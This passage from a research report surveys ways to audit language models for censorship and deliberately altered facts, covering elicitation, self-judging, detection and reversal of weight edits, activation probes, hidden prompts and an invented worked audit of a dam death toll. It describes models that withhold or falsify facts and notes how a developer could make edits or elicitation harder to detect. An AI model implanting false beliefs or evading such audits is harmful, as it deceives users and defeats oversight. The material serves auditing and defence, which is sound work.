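The three most successful kinds of elicitation work in different ways. One shows the model 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the sensitive question. Another has it continue a written document instead of replying as an assistant, which avoids the setting in which it learned to censor itself. The third, honesty fine-tuning, trains it further on honest answers about other subjects. The table gives the share of reference facts recovered over ten answers:

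| Model | No elicitation | Truthful examples | Document completion | Honesty fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 85.9% | 85.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5% | 49.7% | 60.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 92.0% | 86.7% | Not tested |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 87.4% | 91.7% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 67.2% | 80.5% | Not tested |

The best-known result is the rise from about 26% to 73% in the smaller Qwen model. The method requires access to the weights, so an auditor can't repeat it on a closed model. Giving a model truthful examples requires only an ordinary chat service, and on Qwen3-32B this worked better than fine-tuning.

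No method removed all the falsehoods. After honesty fine-tuning, 37% of the smaller Qwen model's individual answers contradicted at least one fact, compared with 45% before. For a fifth of the facts, more of the ten answers still contradicted the fact than mentioned it. Instructing the model to be accurate barely changed the number of facts it gave.

These methods may improve answers without making the model more honest, since examples from random conversations and training on ordinary instructions and replies also helped. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that a long context or extra training disrupts the model's learned habit of withholding information. The reason hardly matters to an auditor if the facts are correct, but a developer might make the method fail by training the model on long conversations about sensitive subjects.

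### Asking a model to judge its own answer

An auditor can also show a model one of its own answers and ask whether the answer is accurate. Casademunt and colleagues did this, presenting the answer as if another model had written it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of untruthful answers flagged and the share of truthful answers passed. Qwen3-32B scored 86%, close to GPT-4.1-mini's 92% on the same answers. The smaller Qwen model scored 83%, compared with 96% for GPT-4.1-mini.

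The smaller model has a high rate of false alarms, which its score does not show. It flagged 95.5% of the untruthful answers but also 29% of the truthful ones. If one answer in ten were false, it would raise about 96 correct flags and 261 false alarms in a set of 1,000 answers, so only 27% of its flags would be right. About 52% of Qwen3-32B's flags would be right. The 29% is also imprecise, because the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 31 truthful answers.

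The wording of the request matters a great deal. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last response contained anything inaccurate, it reported inaccuracies in 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones, which is worse than guessing.

Selective falsification would probably be harder to detect than these scores suggest. The researchers left out answers on which their measures disagreed, such as those that include most of the reference facts but contradict one. An otherwise accurate account of June 1989 with a false death toll could fall into this group. Their test shows that the models can recognise largely untruthful answers, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can find one false sentence in a good answer.

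### When the fact is no longer there

Elicitation worked on these models because they still contained the correct information. Qwen3 sometimes answered correctly without elicitation, and none of the methods supplied facts about the sensitive subjects. Examples and training answers written by the censored models also generally worked better than those from Western models, so the recovered facts can't have come from an American model's text.

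The questions also favoured facts that are hard to filter out, because GPT-5.2 was told to choose the most famous aspects of each subject. No auditing method could recover facts about an obscure protest from a model that never learned about it.

Casademunt and colleagues did not test models with implanted facts. The table shows what an auditor might expect in each case. Only the first row comes from direct tests with censored subjects. The other rows are inferred from the experiments on implanting facts.

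| State of the fact | Elicitation | Self-judging | Questions about consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held but withheld | Often recovers it | Usually flags the false answer | Often bring out true details |
| Replaced by a knowledge edit | May recover the old fact | Uncertain | Likely to expose contradictions |
| Replaced through synthetic documents | Probably returns the implanted claim | Probably passes the false answer | Expose few contradictions if the claim is plausible |
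| Never learned | Returns nothing, or a guess | Little better than guessing | Bring out vague or invented details |

In the last two rows, a model could repeat a falsehood consistently, defend it when challenged and rate it as true. An auditor who relied on elicitation would probably conclude that the model was honest. In a sense it would be, because it would be reporting what its weights contain, so the auditor would need outside evidence to show that the account was wrong.

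Auditors could use matched questions to look for facts that a model never learned. An auditor might choose 50 protests in several countries, each with a similar amount of press coverage, and ask the model about them. If the model knew about most of those in India and Brazil but none of those in China, the auditor could reasonably suspect that the developer had filtered the training data. This would not be proof, because Chinese censors also remove reports from the web before any developer collects them.

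Elicitation could also produce false accusations. A model that has learned to contrast official accounts with unofficial ones might invent a massacre because the prompt implies that somebody is hiding one. The reference-fact scores do little to detect this, since they measure how many listed facts an answer mentions, not how many unlisted claims it makes up. As a control, the auditor could apply the same method to an event that never happened.

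### Whose reference facts?

Testing whether a model states falsehoods requires a set of reference facts, and Casademunt and colleagues took theirs from GPT-4.1-mini, an American model. Other American models extracted and checked the claims. A critic in Beijing could fairly object that the test measures agreement with GPT-4.1-mini. That model's 98% score isn't evidence of its accuracy, because it supplied the facts.

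Some items on the list support the objection. One question concerns 31 August 2019, when Hong Kong police used force inside a metro station. Its reference facts include the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation "further entrenched public suspicion". That is a judgement about public opinion, and an answer could omit it without being dishonest. The list is also one-sided by design, because the extraction prompt was limited to claims that China was likely to censor. An answer would get no credit under the fact count for adding accurate details favourable to the government.

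The researchers guarded against error by using repetition and a second model from another company. These methods remove many random mistakes but protect only weakly against shared bias, because American models learn from much the same web pages.

Many of the facts on the list don't depend on an American point of view. For example, the list includes the charge against Liu Xiaobo, inciting subversion of state power, and a Chinese court convicted him of it. The Chinese models also stated most of the listed facts once the researchers used elicitation. This makes it hard to dismiss the facts as claims only an American model would make, although it isn't fully independent confirmation because Chinese developers also train on foreign text.

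The objection therefore weakens the exact percentages more than the main finding. An auditor could answer most of it by checking each fact against documents instead of another model, separating events from judgements, and publishing the list of facts. Liu and colleagues' method avoids the dispute because it only tests whether a model treats two identical requests differently, so it can't show that an answer is false.

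### Unreliable judges and small samples

Most of these studies use language models to grade the answers, since people can't read tens of thousands of them. Frank compared three AI judges with a human on 96 answers and reports detailed results for two of them. The human labelled 16% of the answers as official evasion, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 32% and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 45%. The human agreed with Gemini on only 14 of the 43 answers it labelled as evasive, and considered most of the other 29 partly factual or accurate.

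A second person graded the same answers and agreed almost perfectly with the first about which were evasive, so the first grader wasn't simply lenient. The AI judges seem to treat incomplete answers as political ones. An auditor who relied on Gemini's labels would have reported nearly three times as much evasion as either person found.

AI judges do much better on simpler questions. They agreed with Frank's human grader in nearly 90% of cases when they only had to choose between invented, not invented and refused. Liu and colleagues had two AI reviewers code refusals, and the results closely matched those of human coders on 480 responses. Framing is harder to measure. Yang and colleagues' two judges agreed that Chinese models use official framing more often than others, but one put the ratio at 1.6 and the other at 3.2. AI judges may therefore correctly identify which model is more slanted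 even when they can't reliably measure the size of the difference.

Small sets of questions can mislead even more badly. Frank screened 46 models for a tendency to censor questions about China but not the matched questions about other countries, first with 8 pairs and then with 32. These are the gaps, in percentage points:

| Model | 8 pairs | 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | +88 | +9 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | +75 | −3 |
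| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| Baidu Ernie | −50 | +74 |

Of the 38 models with usable results in the larger screen, 29 had gaps of less than 10 points in either direction. Only four had gaps above 20 points: Ernie, Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Meituan and, surprisingly, Amazon's Nova.

Frank attributes the changes to noise. With 8 pairs, one different answer moves the gap by 12.5 points, and the 95% margin of error can reach 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 8), or 49 points. With 32 pairs, the margin can still reach about 25 points, so the larger screen can't reliably rank models with similar gaps.

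Chance alone can't easily explain a fall from 88 points to 9. If Kimi really censored 9% of the questions about China and none of the others, the probability that it would censor at least seven out of eight would be less than one in a million. The first eight questions may have been unusually provocative, or the service or the scoring may have changed between the screens. Asking more questions would not fix either problem, so the auditor would also have to choose the questions before seeing any answers and record which version of the model answered.

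## Detecting altered facts in a model's weights and activations

An auditor who can examine a model's weights and activations might find an alteration that the model's answers alone can't prove, and sometimes undo it. Much depends on whether the auditor has a list of suspect facts, a set of practice edits, a copy of the model from before the change, or only the altered model.

### Checking a list of suspect facts

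A knowledge edit tends to make a model unusually confident in the new answer. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured this on 1,000 facts. GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 0.045 before editing, and it gave the false replacements an average of 0.87 after ROME edits.

In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used this confidence to detect edits. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four methods and trained a simple classifier to tell edited facts from unedited ones. For each fact, the classifier received the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities and the last layer's activations just before the answer. It needed only 126 training examples, half of them edited.

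The table gives F1 scores, 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged facts that are edited and recall R is the share of edited facts that the classifier flags. Each range covers two models and two datasets.

| Editing method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% |
| MALMEN | 62–76% |
| MEND | 54–81% |
| None (control) | 46–50% |

MEND and MALMEN use a second network to calculate the changes to the weights. MEND also raises the model's confidence in unedited facts, which makes the edited ones harder to pick out.

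These scores would be much worse in a real audit, where most facts are probably unedited. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 facts, 10 of them edited. If the scores came from equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, the best ROME result implies a false alarm rate of about 1.4%, so the auditor would get about 10 correct flags and 14 false ones. For MEMIT edits to GPT-J on the harder dataset, the false alarm rate would be about 20%, and only 4% of the flags would be correct. Famous facts may be especially likely to cause false alarms, because a model can also be very confident about something it has read thousands of times.

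The auditor also has to know which editing method to look for, but doesn't need examples of edits to the suspect model itself. A classifier trained on edits to the original GPT-2 XL scored 95% on ROME edits to a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, compared with 97% on the original. An auditor could therefore train a classifier on edits to a public base model and then use it to check chatbots built on that model.

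### Recovering the inserted answer

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes a method that needs no list of facts. It tries to read the inserted answer directly from the edited matrix, so that an edit placing the Space Needle in Paris would produce the word "Paris". It works in four steps:

1. Make 600 practice edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, and keep the edited matrix from each.
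2. Put one of these matrices back into the model and feed the model five meaningless tokens, the same five every time.
3. Train the other weights in one layer until the model responds to each matrix with the answer that the edit inserted.
4. Put the suspect matrix into the model and see which answer comes out.

The method recovered the inserted answer from new ROME edits to the same 20 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and employers, 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 98% for GPT-J, 96% for Llama 3 and 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. The lowest average, for a variant of ROME on Qwen, was just under 89%. Accuracy was only slightly lower, between 85% and nearly 100%, on 11 kinds of fact that were not in the training set.

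The answer alone doesn't identify the edited fact, since "Paris" could be the new location of a tower or a company, or someone's new place of death. A separate classifier can predict the kind of fact from the matrix, but for Llama 3 its accuracy was 92% when choosing between two kinds and only 27% when choosing among 30.

The researchers made their practice edits to the original model, but the method is meant for an auditor who doesn't have the original matrix. An auditor with the original model could simply subtract its matrix from the suspect one. Making the practice edits to the suspect model might work instead, but that is a different test.

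### Removing the edit

The paper's reversal method needs no training. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W' = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is one column multiplied by one row, with a size σ, and the pieces are ordered from largest to smallest. A ROME edit adds a rank-one change, which is also one column multiplied by one row. The edit must be strong enough to override what the model learned in training, so it can become the largest piece in the sum.

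For example, suppose the original matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and an edit adds 9 to the last entry. The edited matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 10), so its pieces have sizes 10 and 2. Dropping the larger piece leaves rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), which removes both the edit and the original 1. A real matrix has thousands of pieces, so losing a few does much less damage.

In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. For GPT-J the figure was 0.77. In Llama 3 it was only 0.20, and the next three pieces resembled the edit more closely than the largest did. The auditor therefore has to drop more pieces from newer models. These are the best results for single ROME edits:

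| Model | Pieces dropped | Original answer restored | Inserted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The method is better at removing an edit than at recovering the old answer. Before editing, GPT-2 XL placed National Highway 45 in Georgia. After an edit it answered Venezuela, and after the reversal it answered Mexico. In Qwen, the reversal failed to remove about a quarter of the edits, including one that made the model name Nissan as the manufacturer of the BMW 5 Series. An answer counts as "restored" if the model's next token matches its token before the edit, even if that token was wrong.

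*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes weight edits as difficult to revert without access to the original model. That overstates the difficulty for single ROME edits to the GPT models, but the Qwen results partly support it.

The decomposition can also help an auditor who doesn't know whether a model has been edited. The researchers dropped between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for each of 100 Wikipedia passages. Unedited GPT-J gave an average of 1.37 per passage, and edited GPT-J gave 2.46. The averages for Llama 3 were closer, at 1.36 unedited and 1.84 edited. An auditor would need to know how much this number varies among unedited models before treating a high count as a sign of editing.

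### Bringing back the old answer

Holmov and colleagues asked whether edits to different facts rely on the same weights. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some of the edited weights and sets the rest to zero. They trained the mask to make the original answer more probable than the inserted one, while removing few weights and keeping the model's general behaviour close to the original.

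For ROME, one mask was trained on 3,000 edits and tested on 1,700 others. Depending on the method and model, the mask removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer. It made the original answer more probable again for 68% to 82% of the new edits. For 60% to 78%, the model's top prediction also matched its prediction before editing.

The mask worked on edits it had not been trained on, so the edits must have something in common. Holmov and colleagues traced it to the attention mechanism. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much as usual to the probability of the new answer, and later attention heads amplified this signal. The later feed-forward networks behaved much as they had before the edit. The mask removed the surge in attention. When it was kept in place during new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

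The researchers conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without erasing them. The evidence is fairly strong, and the result isn't surprising, since a ROME edit changes one matrix and leaves every other copy of the fact unchanged. However, the training and test edits covered the same ten kinds of fact, so the mask may work less well on a new kind.

An auditor can also recover the old answer without changing the weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 artificial tokens that goes in front of every question. They trained it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, using three models and five editing methods, including AlphaEdit. On average, it restored the model's original top prediction for 80% of the facts, while a mask like Holmov and colleagues' restored about 73%. A prefix trained on one editing method also worked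 on the others, with success rates of 74% to 83%.

Artificial tokens don't correspond to any text, so a user can't type them into a chatbot. Baser and colleagues therefore also searched for a prefix of ordinary tokens, which restored 49% of the original predictions. An auditor needs the model's weights to find such a prefix, but can then use it through a normal chat service. If the service runs a model whose weights are public, this works much better than guessing at prompts.

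But a recovered answer doesn't prove that somebody edited the model. When Baser and colleagues applied their artificial prefixes to unedited models, the share of facts the models stated correctly rose from 36% to 55% on average. In Llama 3, it rose by 10 to 25 percentage points. The masks usually made unedited models less accurate. An auditor has to run the same test on a model known to be unedited, and only a clear difference between the two models' results would count as evidence of editing.

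*The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes a method that needs neither practice edits nor the original model. A model usually splits a given word into the same tokens every time, but an auditor with the weights can feed it a different split, such as "Ti-anan-men" instead of "Tian-anmen". The method searches through alternative splits of a question to detect whether somebody has modified the fact and reconstruct the earlier answer. It probably works because an edit is tied to the activations that the usual tokens produce, while pretraining exposes a model to many spellings, typos and fragments of the same name. The search requires running the model many times for each fact.

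### Comparing with an earlier version

An auditor can detect an edit much more easily with a copy of the model from before the edit. Getting that copy is realistic when somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, altered it and passed it on, because the developer's original is still public. It is less realistic when the developer made the edit before release.

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows where the weights changed. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that the difference also reveals the subjects of the edited facts. They start with the rank of the difference matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows it has. For a batch of MEMIT edits, the rank normally equals the number of edited facts.

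They then multiply the difference by C, the summary of ordinary text that the editing formula uses to limit damage to other facts. This cancels the formula's correction and leaves a matrix whose rows are mixtures of the edited subjects' keys. A list of candidate subjects supplies the names. For each candidate, the original model produces a key k, and the auditor calculates how much of it lies in the space that these rows span:

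score = |Vᵀk| / |k|

The columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the space. Suppose the only edit was to a fact about the Space Needle, whose key is (1, 0). The Space Needle would score 1, a similar landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.6, and an unrelated subject with the key (0, 1) would score 0.

The method identified 93% to 100% of the edited subjects in three models, for batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits made with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. An auditor doesn't need the exact C, since an estimate from 100 text samples worked about as well as one from 100,000. Using only the output probabilities of the two models, the researchers identified 43% to 69% of the subjects in batches of 100 edits to Llama 3.

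To find out what the edit changed about a subject, Sun and colleagues look for the question on which the model's uncertainty has dropped sharply. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and near zero when one token has almost all of it. For MEMIT edits on one dataset, the right wording of the question was the top candidate about half the time and among the top 20 at least 94% of the time. The auditor can then ask both models the question and compare their answers.

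The method can only find subjects on the candidate list. This is less of a problem when auditors are looking for official narratives than for most other edits, because they can list the people, places and events that a government is known to be sensitive about. The 646 censored topics from China Digital Times would be a reasonable start.

However, a low rank doesn't prove that the change was a knowledge edit, because some efficient forms of ordinary fine-tuning also restrict each matrix to a low-rank change. Rounding or retraining the weights after editing adds small changes everywhere, so the rank no longer equals the number of edits, though the largest pieces may still stand out. A developer who expected this kind of audit could also make the edits harder to identify.

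### Traces of training on false documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, so there may be no single matrix to examine. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) instead compares the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. The researchers ran both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each. They then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across the texts for each token position.

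The average difference carried information about the training documents, which the researchers extracted in two ways. They converted the difference into the tokens it makes most probable, and they added a magnified version of it to the activations while the fine-tuned model wrote. One small model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its tokens included words such as "culinary", and when the researchers added the magnified difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began a cake recipe.

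The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights, including 20 that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. An AI agent received these readings, questioned the original and fine-tuned versions of each model, and described what it thought the fine-tuning was for. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying details.

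In the cake example, the agent still missed the important part, the false facts. It correctly concluded that the training concerned technical baking instructions, and its description scored 3 out of 5. In an audit of official narratives, the same method might reveal that a developer had trained a model heavily on documents about June 1989. The auditor would then have to question the model about that month to find out whether the documents were true.

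The trace is probably a form of overfitting caused by all the documents sharing a subject. It mostly disappears when the training also includes ordinary text. Slocum and colleagues included such text, so this method might find little in their models. A commercial developer's post-training is also far more varied than a set of articles about cakes.

Comparing two versions of a model shows only what changed between them. If the false documents were already in the pretraining text, both versions would contain the falsehood and the comparison would not reveal it. The crosscoder method that found a party-alignment direction in Qwen3-8B avoids this problem by comparing models from different developers, but such models also differ in many ways unrelated to manipulation.

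Activation oracles, a newer way to read activations, are language models that researchers train to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An auditor could ask an oracle what subject a model was fine-tuned on, without inspecting lists of tokens. But an oracle can make things up like any other language model, so its answers are only leads for the auditor to check.

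### What a probe can prove

Probes produce some of the most impressive results in this field, but some of those results mean very little. Frank trained a probe on 48 prompts, half of them sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and it classified all 48 correctly in every layer tested. This does not by itself prove that the models contain a special mechanism for political censorship.

Frank then trained the same kind of probe to tell food from technology, science from history, and geography from music, and it scored 100% each time. It also scored 100% in nearly every layer after Frank randomly shuffled the "sensitive" and "ordinary" labels.

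The reason is simple algebra. A probe looks for a vector w that gives the right label y for the activations x of each prompt:

w · x₁ = y₁, w · x₂ = y₂, …, w · x₄₈ = y₄₈

That makes 48 equations, but w has 4,096 unknown entries, so some w almost always satisfies all the equations, whatever the labels are.

Testing the probe on prompts it wasn't trained on removes this advantage. Probes trained on shuffled labels then scored about 50%, the same as guessing, while those trained on the real labels scored 73% to 100% across eight models. The earlier averages of 93.8% or more, for subjects left out of the training, come from each model's best layer, which Frank chose after seeing the results. Averaging over the middle layers instead lowers GLM-4's score from 94.8% to 78.8% and Phi-4-mini's from 99.0% to 83.3%. Two of the six subjects, Hong Kong and Covid, have only one sensitive prompt each.

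Even a perfect score on new subjects wouldn't prove censorship, since Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored as well as most of the Chinese models. A model can learn from ordinary newspapers that Tiananmen Square is a sensitive subject.

Frank sorts claims based on probes into four levels of evidence, from weakest to strongest. An auditor could apply them to altered facts as follows:

| Level | What the auditor has shown | What remains open |
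|---|---|---|
| Separation of the training examples | A probe can sort the prompts it learned from | Almost everything, since random labels pass too |
| Generalisation to new examples | The activations contain information about the concept | Whether the model uses that information |
| Causal intervention | Changing the direction changes the answers | What else the direction carries |
| Analysis of failures | The errors after the intervention reveal what the direction is mixed up with | Who caused the pattern, and why |

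Frank's example of the highest level is Qwen3-8B confusing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. The classifier in *Has this Fact been Edited?* reaches the second level, because it worked on facts outside its training set and did no better than guessing on an unedited model.

The tests of belief depth suggest that truth probes may catch a crude knowledge edit but miss a falsehood implanted by training on synthetic documents.

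### Many edits, newer methods and larger models

An official narrative about one event might need several dozen edits, while most of the methods for tracing and reversing edits began with one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* also tests its reversal method on 1,000 edits, either all at once or in batches of 100. The table gives the share of original answers restored:

| Method and model | One edit | 1,000 at once | 1,000 in batches |
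|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 47% | 49% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 75% | 67% | Not tested |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64% | 63% | 62% |

The number of edits therefore matters less than the combination of method and model. But AlphaEdit's changes are much less concentrated than ROME's. To get 64% for a single edit to Llama 3, the researchers had to drop 2,162 pieces from each edited matrix, more than half of the total. They found that Llama 3 kept its other abilities after they dropped 15 pieces to reverse ROME edits, but it might not after dropping 2,162.

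Recovering the inserted answer from the matrix was only 2% to 3% accurate for models edited with AlphaEdit, so an auditor who used the method on such a model would nearly always get a wrong answer. The researchers think accuracy was this low because AlphaEdit avoids making the model overconfident in the new answer. With MEMIT, accuracy was 91% for Qwen but 66% for Mistral.

The signs of editing are also weaker in newer models. ROME makes the rows of the edited matrix far more similar to one another in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so the edited layer is easy to find. ROME has no such effect in Llama 3. Holmov and colleagues found that the rise in confidence after a ROME edit was about 3.8 times the typical variation between facts in GPT-2 XL, but about a third of that variation in Llama 3.2.

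GPT-2 XL and GPT-J date from 2019 and 2021, and none of the models in these editing studies has more than about 8 billion weights. Today's open-weight chatbots can have hundreds of billions. The algebra of a rank-one change should be the same in a larger matrix, so comparing a model with an earlier version should still work. Methods that depend on an edit being unusually prominent are less certain to work on larger models.

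None of the methods for reversing edits was tested on facts implanted by synthetic documents. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves detecting ordinary fine-tuning to future work. The tests are therefore weakest on the method a developer with enough resources would probably choose.

### Changes made while the model runs

Inspecting the weights won't reveal a hidden prompt or activation steering, because neither changes them.

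Auditors can sometimes detect hidden prompts from a model's output probabilities. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) put a false fact and some worked examples before a question, where a user would not see them. A classifier that received only the ten highest probabilities for the next token distinguished these questions from ordinary ones with F1 scores of 83% to 86% in three models. Some commercial services have provided these ten probabilities, so the method doesn't always require access to the model's weights or activations.

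The test was easier than a real audit. Every edited question had hidden text in front of it and no unedited question did, so the classifier may have learned to detect hidden text in general. Most commercial chatbots have a system prompt, usually for harmless reasons, so such a classifier could flag them wrongly. A fairer comparison would have put an equally long but truthful prompt in front of the unedited questions.

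Youssef and colleagues also trained special tokens that, when placed between the hidden prompt and the question, make the model ignore the prompt. In several models, the tokens restored more than 80% of the original answers. The most effective were artificial tokens, which only someone who controls the model can insert.

Activation steering is harder to test from outside because there is no hidden text to neutralise. If the operator claims to run a public model, the auditor can run their own copy, send both the same questions and compare the output probabilities. Steering that affects every question should shift these probabilities even on harmless subjects, but the auditor would miss steering that switches on only for questions about Tiananmen Square unless they asked about it.

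If a developer removes a direction permanently by changing the weights, the change becomes visible again. Removing the direction v from everything that a matrix W writes gives:

W' = W − v(vᵀW)

The difference between each altered matrix and its original is one column multiplied by one row, as in a ROME edit, but every altered matrix has the same column v. An auditor with the original weights could recover v and test what it does.

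A mismatch between a service and its public model can also have an innocent cause, such as the compression that brought refusals back in Perplexity's R1-1776. Auditors can establish from the comparison that users are not getting the published model's answers, but they would need the operator's records to tell whether the cause was steering, a prompt or compression.

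## From a suspicious answer to a finding: a worked audit

Suppose a dam fails above the town of Karveld. The government puts the death toll at 31. Volunteers compile a list of 212 names from hospital registers and burial records. Two years later, the country's most popular chatbot gives the toll as 31 and mentions no other figure, and an auditor tries to find out why. The case and all its numbers are invented.

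The auditor has five explanations to test:

- Ignorance: the model never learned about the list.
- Inherited slant: the model learned from text in which the official figure is far more common than the other one.
- An outside filter: a hidden prompt, a web search or a filter around the model determines the figure.
- A trained policy: post-training taught the model to prefer official figures on sensitive events.
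- An altered fact: somebody changed this one fact, through a knowledge edit or training on false documents.

### Preserving the answer

The company can change its chatbot at any time, so the auditor starts by saving the transcripts, with their times and the version name the service displays. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical investigation in which a regulator saves the same records, then learns that the developer has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators need "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an answer and the exact model, settings and retrieved documents behind it. Without it, the auditor can't be sure that the model being tested is the one that gave the answer. Any hidden prompt is usually lost too, unless the operator logs it.

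The auditor also checks the volunteers' list and finds nine duplicates. The official toll is still far too low, but the audit should claim at least 203 deaths instead of 212.

### Ignorance and inherited slant

The auditor asks the model for the death toll 50 times, in separate conversations, and gets 31 every time. To test whether the model knows of any other figure, the auditor has it continue an article about disaster memorials that gives no figures. The model writes that volunteers in Karveld collected 212 names. It is very unlikely to have guessed that number, so it must have learned about the list.

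To test for inherited slant, the auditor asks the model about 32 other disasters in the same country. For each one, independent records contradict the official toll, and the balance of official and independent coverage is similar to Karveld's. The model gives the independent figure every time.

This result makes a broad slant very unlikely. If the model repeated the official figure for half of such disasters, the chance of finding no case in 32 would be about one in four billion. But the model could still repeat it for a smaller share, p. The largest p that fits the result at 95% confidence satisfies:

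(1 − p)³² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 9%

If the country had 400 such disasters, the model could therefore be repeating the official toll for about 36 of them. To bring the limit down to 1%, the auditor would need 299 questions with no discrepancies. Both calculations assume the auditor picked the disasters at random.

### An outside filter

The company also sells access through an API, where the auditor can switch off web search and leave the system prompt empty. The answer is still 31. That rules out web search and any filter that exists only on the website, but the company could still be adding a hidden prompt to API requests. Because the company has published the model's weights, the auditor can run the model on a separate machine with no prompt or filter. The answer is 31 again, so the figure comes from the weights.

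Auditors can also use an API to detect when a model changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single token of output many times and compares its average log probability with earlier measurements. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. If a service returns only text, auditors can compare features such as word counts and the share of long words over time, as *You've Changed* (2025) does.

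Neither test identifies the cause of a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, compression, distillation and a new system prompt among the possibilities. The date of a change is also weak evidence of its cause. Suppose the Karveld model changed in the week after the ministry published its final report on the disaster. If the company updates its model every 14 days, there was a 50% chance of an update that week regardless of the report.

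### A trained policy or an altered fact

The 32 questions make a broad policy of preferring official tolls unlikely, but the company could have trained the model on a short list of events. Recovering the number 212 doesn't show whether it did, because knowledge edits often leave the old fact in the weights too.

The auditor could invent a disaster, give the model an official report of 12 deaths and a hospital report of 90, and ask how many people died. A model trained to favor official figures should tend to answer 12, but there is no particular reason to expect that from a model with one altered fact. The auditor would first have to try the test on models known to have a trained policy or an altered fact. The test would also miss a policy that applies only to named events.

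The auditor could also scan the model for altered facts, but rare alterations make this unreliable. Suppose that somebody has altered 10 of 10,000 facts, and that a detector catches 95% of altered facts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- Correct flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- Share of flags that are correct: 9.5 ÷ 109.4 ≈ 8.7%

A second detector with the same error rates, used only on the flagged facts, would raise the share to about 90%, but only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the model's unusual confidence in an answer, they will tend to raise the same false alarms.

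A flag on the Karveld toll is more likely to be correct than a flag from the scan, because the auditor already had a reason to suspect the toll figure. If the chance of an alteration was one in five before the test, a flag raises it to 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.008), or about 96%. The one in five is a judgement, though, and someone who thinks the auditor is biased will start from a lower figure.

The company's previous version gives the toll as "more than 200", so the answer changed between the two versions. The company trained the new version for several more months, and nearly every weight has changed. New articles from state media could have shifted the answer during that training without anyone at the company intending it. A knowledge edit would have been the most likely explanation if only a few matrices had differed and the difference had been related to the Karveld dam.

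Only the training records can show whether the company deliberately altered the fact. If they contain 3,000 documents about Karveld that the company generated, along with an instruction to give the toll as 31 in each one, the auditor can conclude that it did.

### What each level of access can separate

The auditor in this case was lucky to get the records. The table shows where the audit would have stopped with less access.

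| Access | What it adds | What the auditor still can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Repeated, matched and indirect questions | An outside filter, a trained policy, an altered fact or a narrow inherited slant |
| API | Control over search and the visible system prompt; sometimes token probabilities | A hidden prompt and a change to the weights |
| Open weights | Tests without any prompt or filter; probes and other internal methods | A narrow inherited slant, a narrow trained policy and an altered fact |
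| Earlier checkpoints | When and where the weights changed | Deliberate training and a side effect of new text |
| Training records | The documents, labels and instructions used | The company's own decision and a government's order |

The last column omits ignorance because the model's output showed that it had learned about the list. Without that output, the auditor would have needed the training records to tell whether the developer had removed the list.

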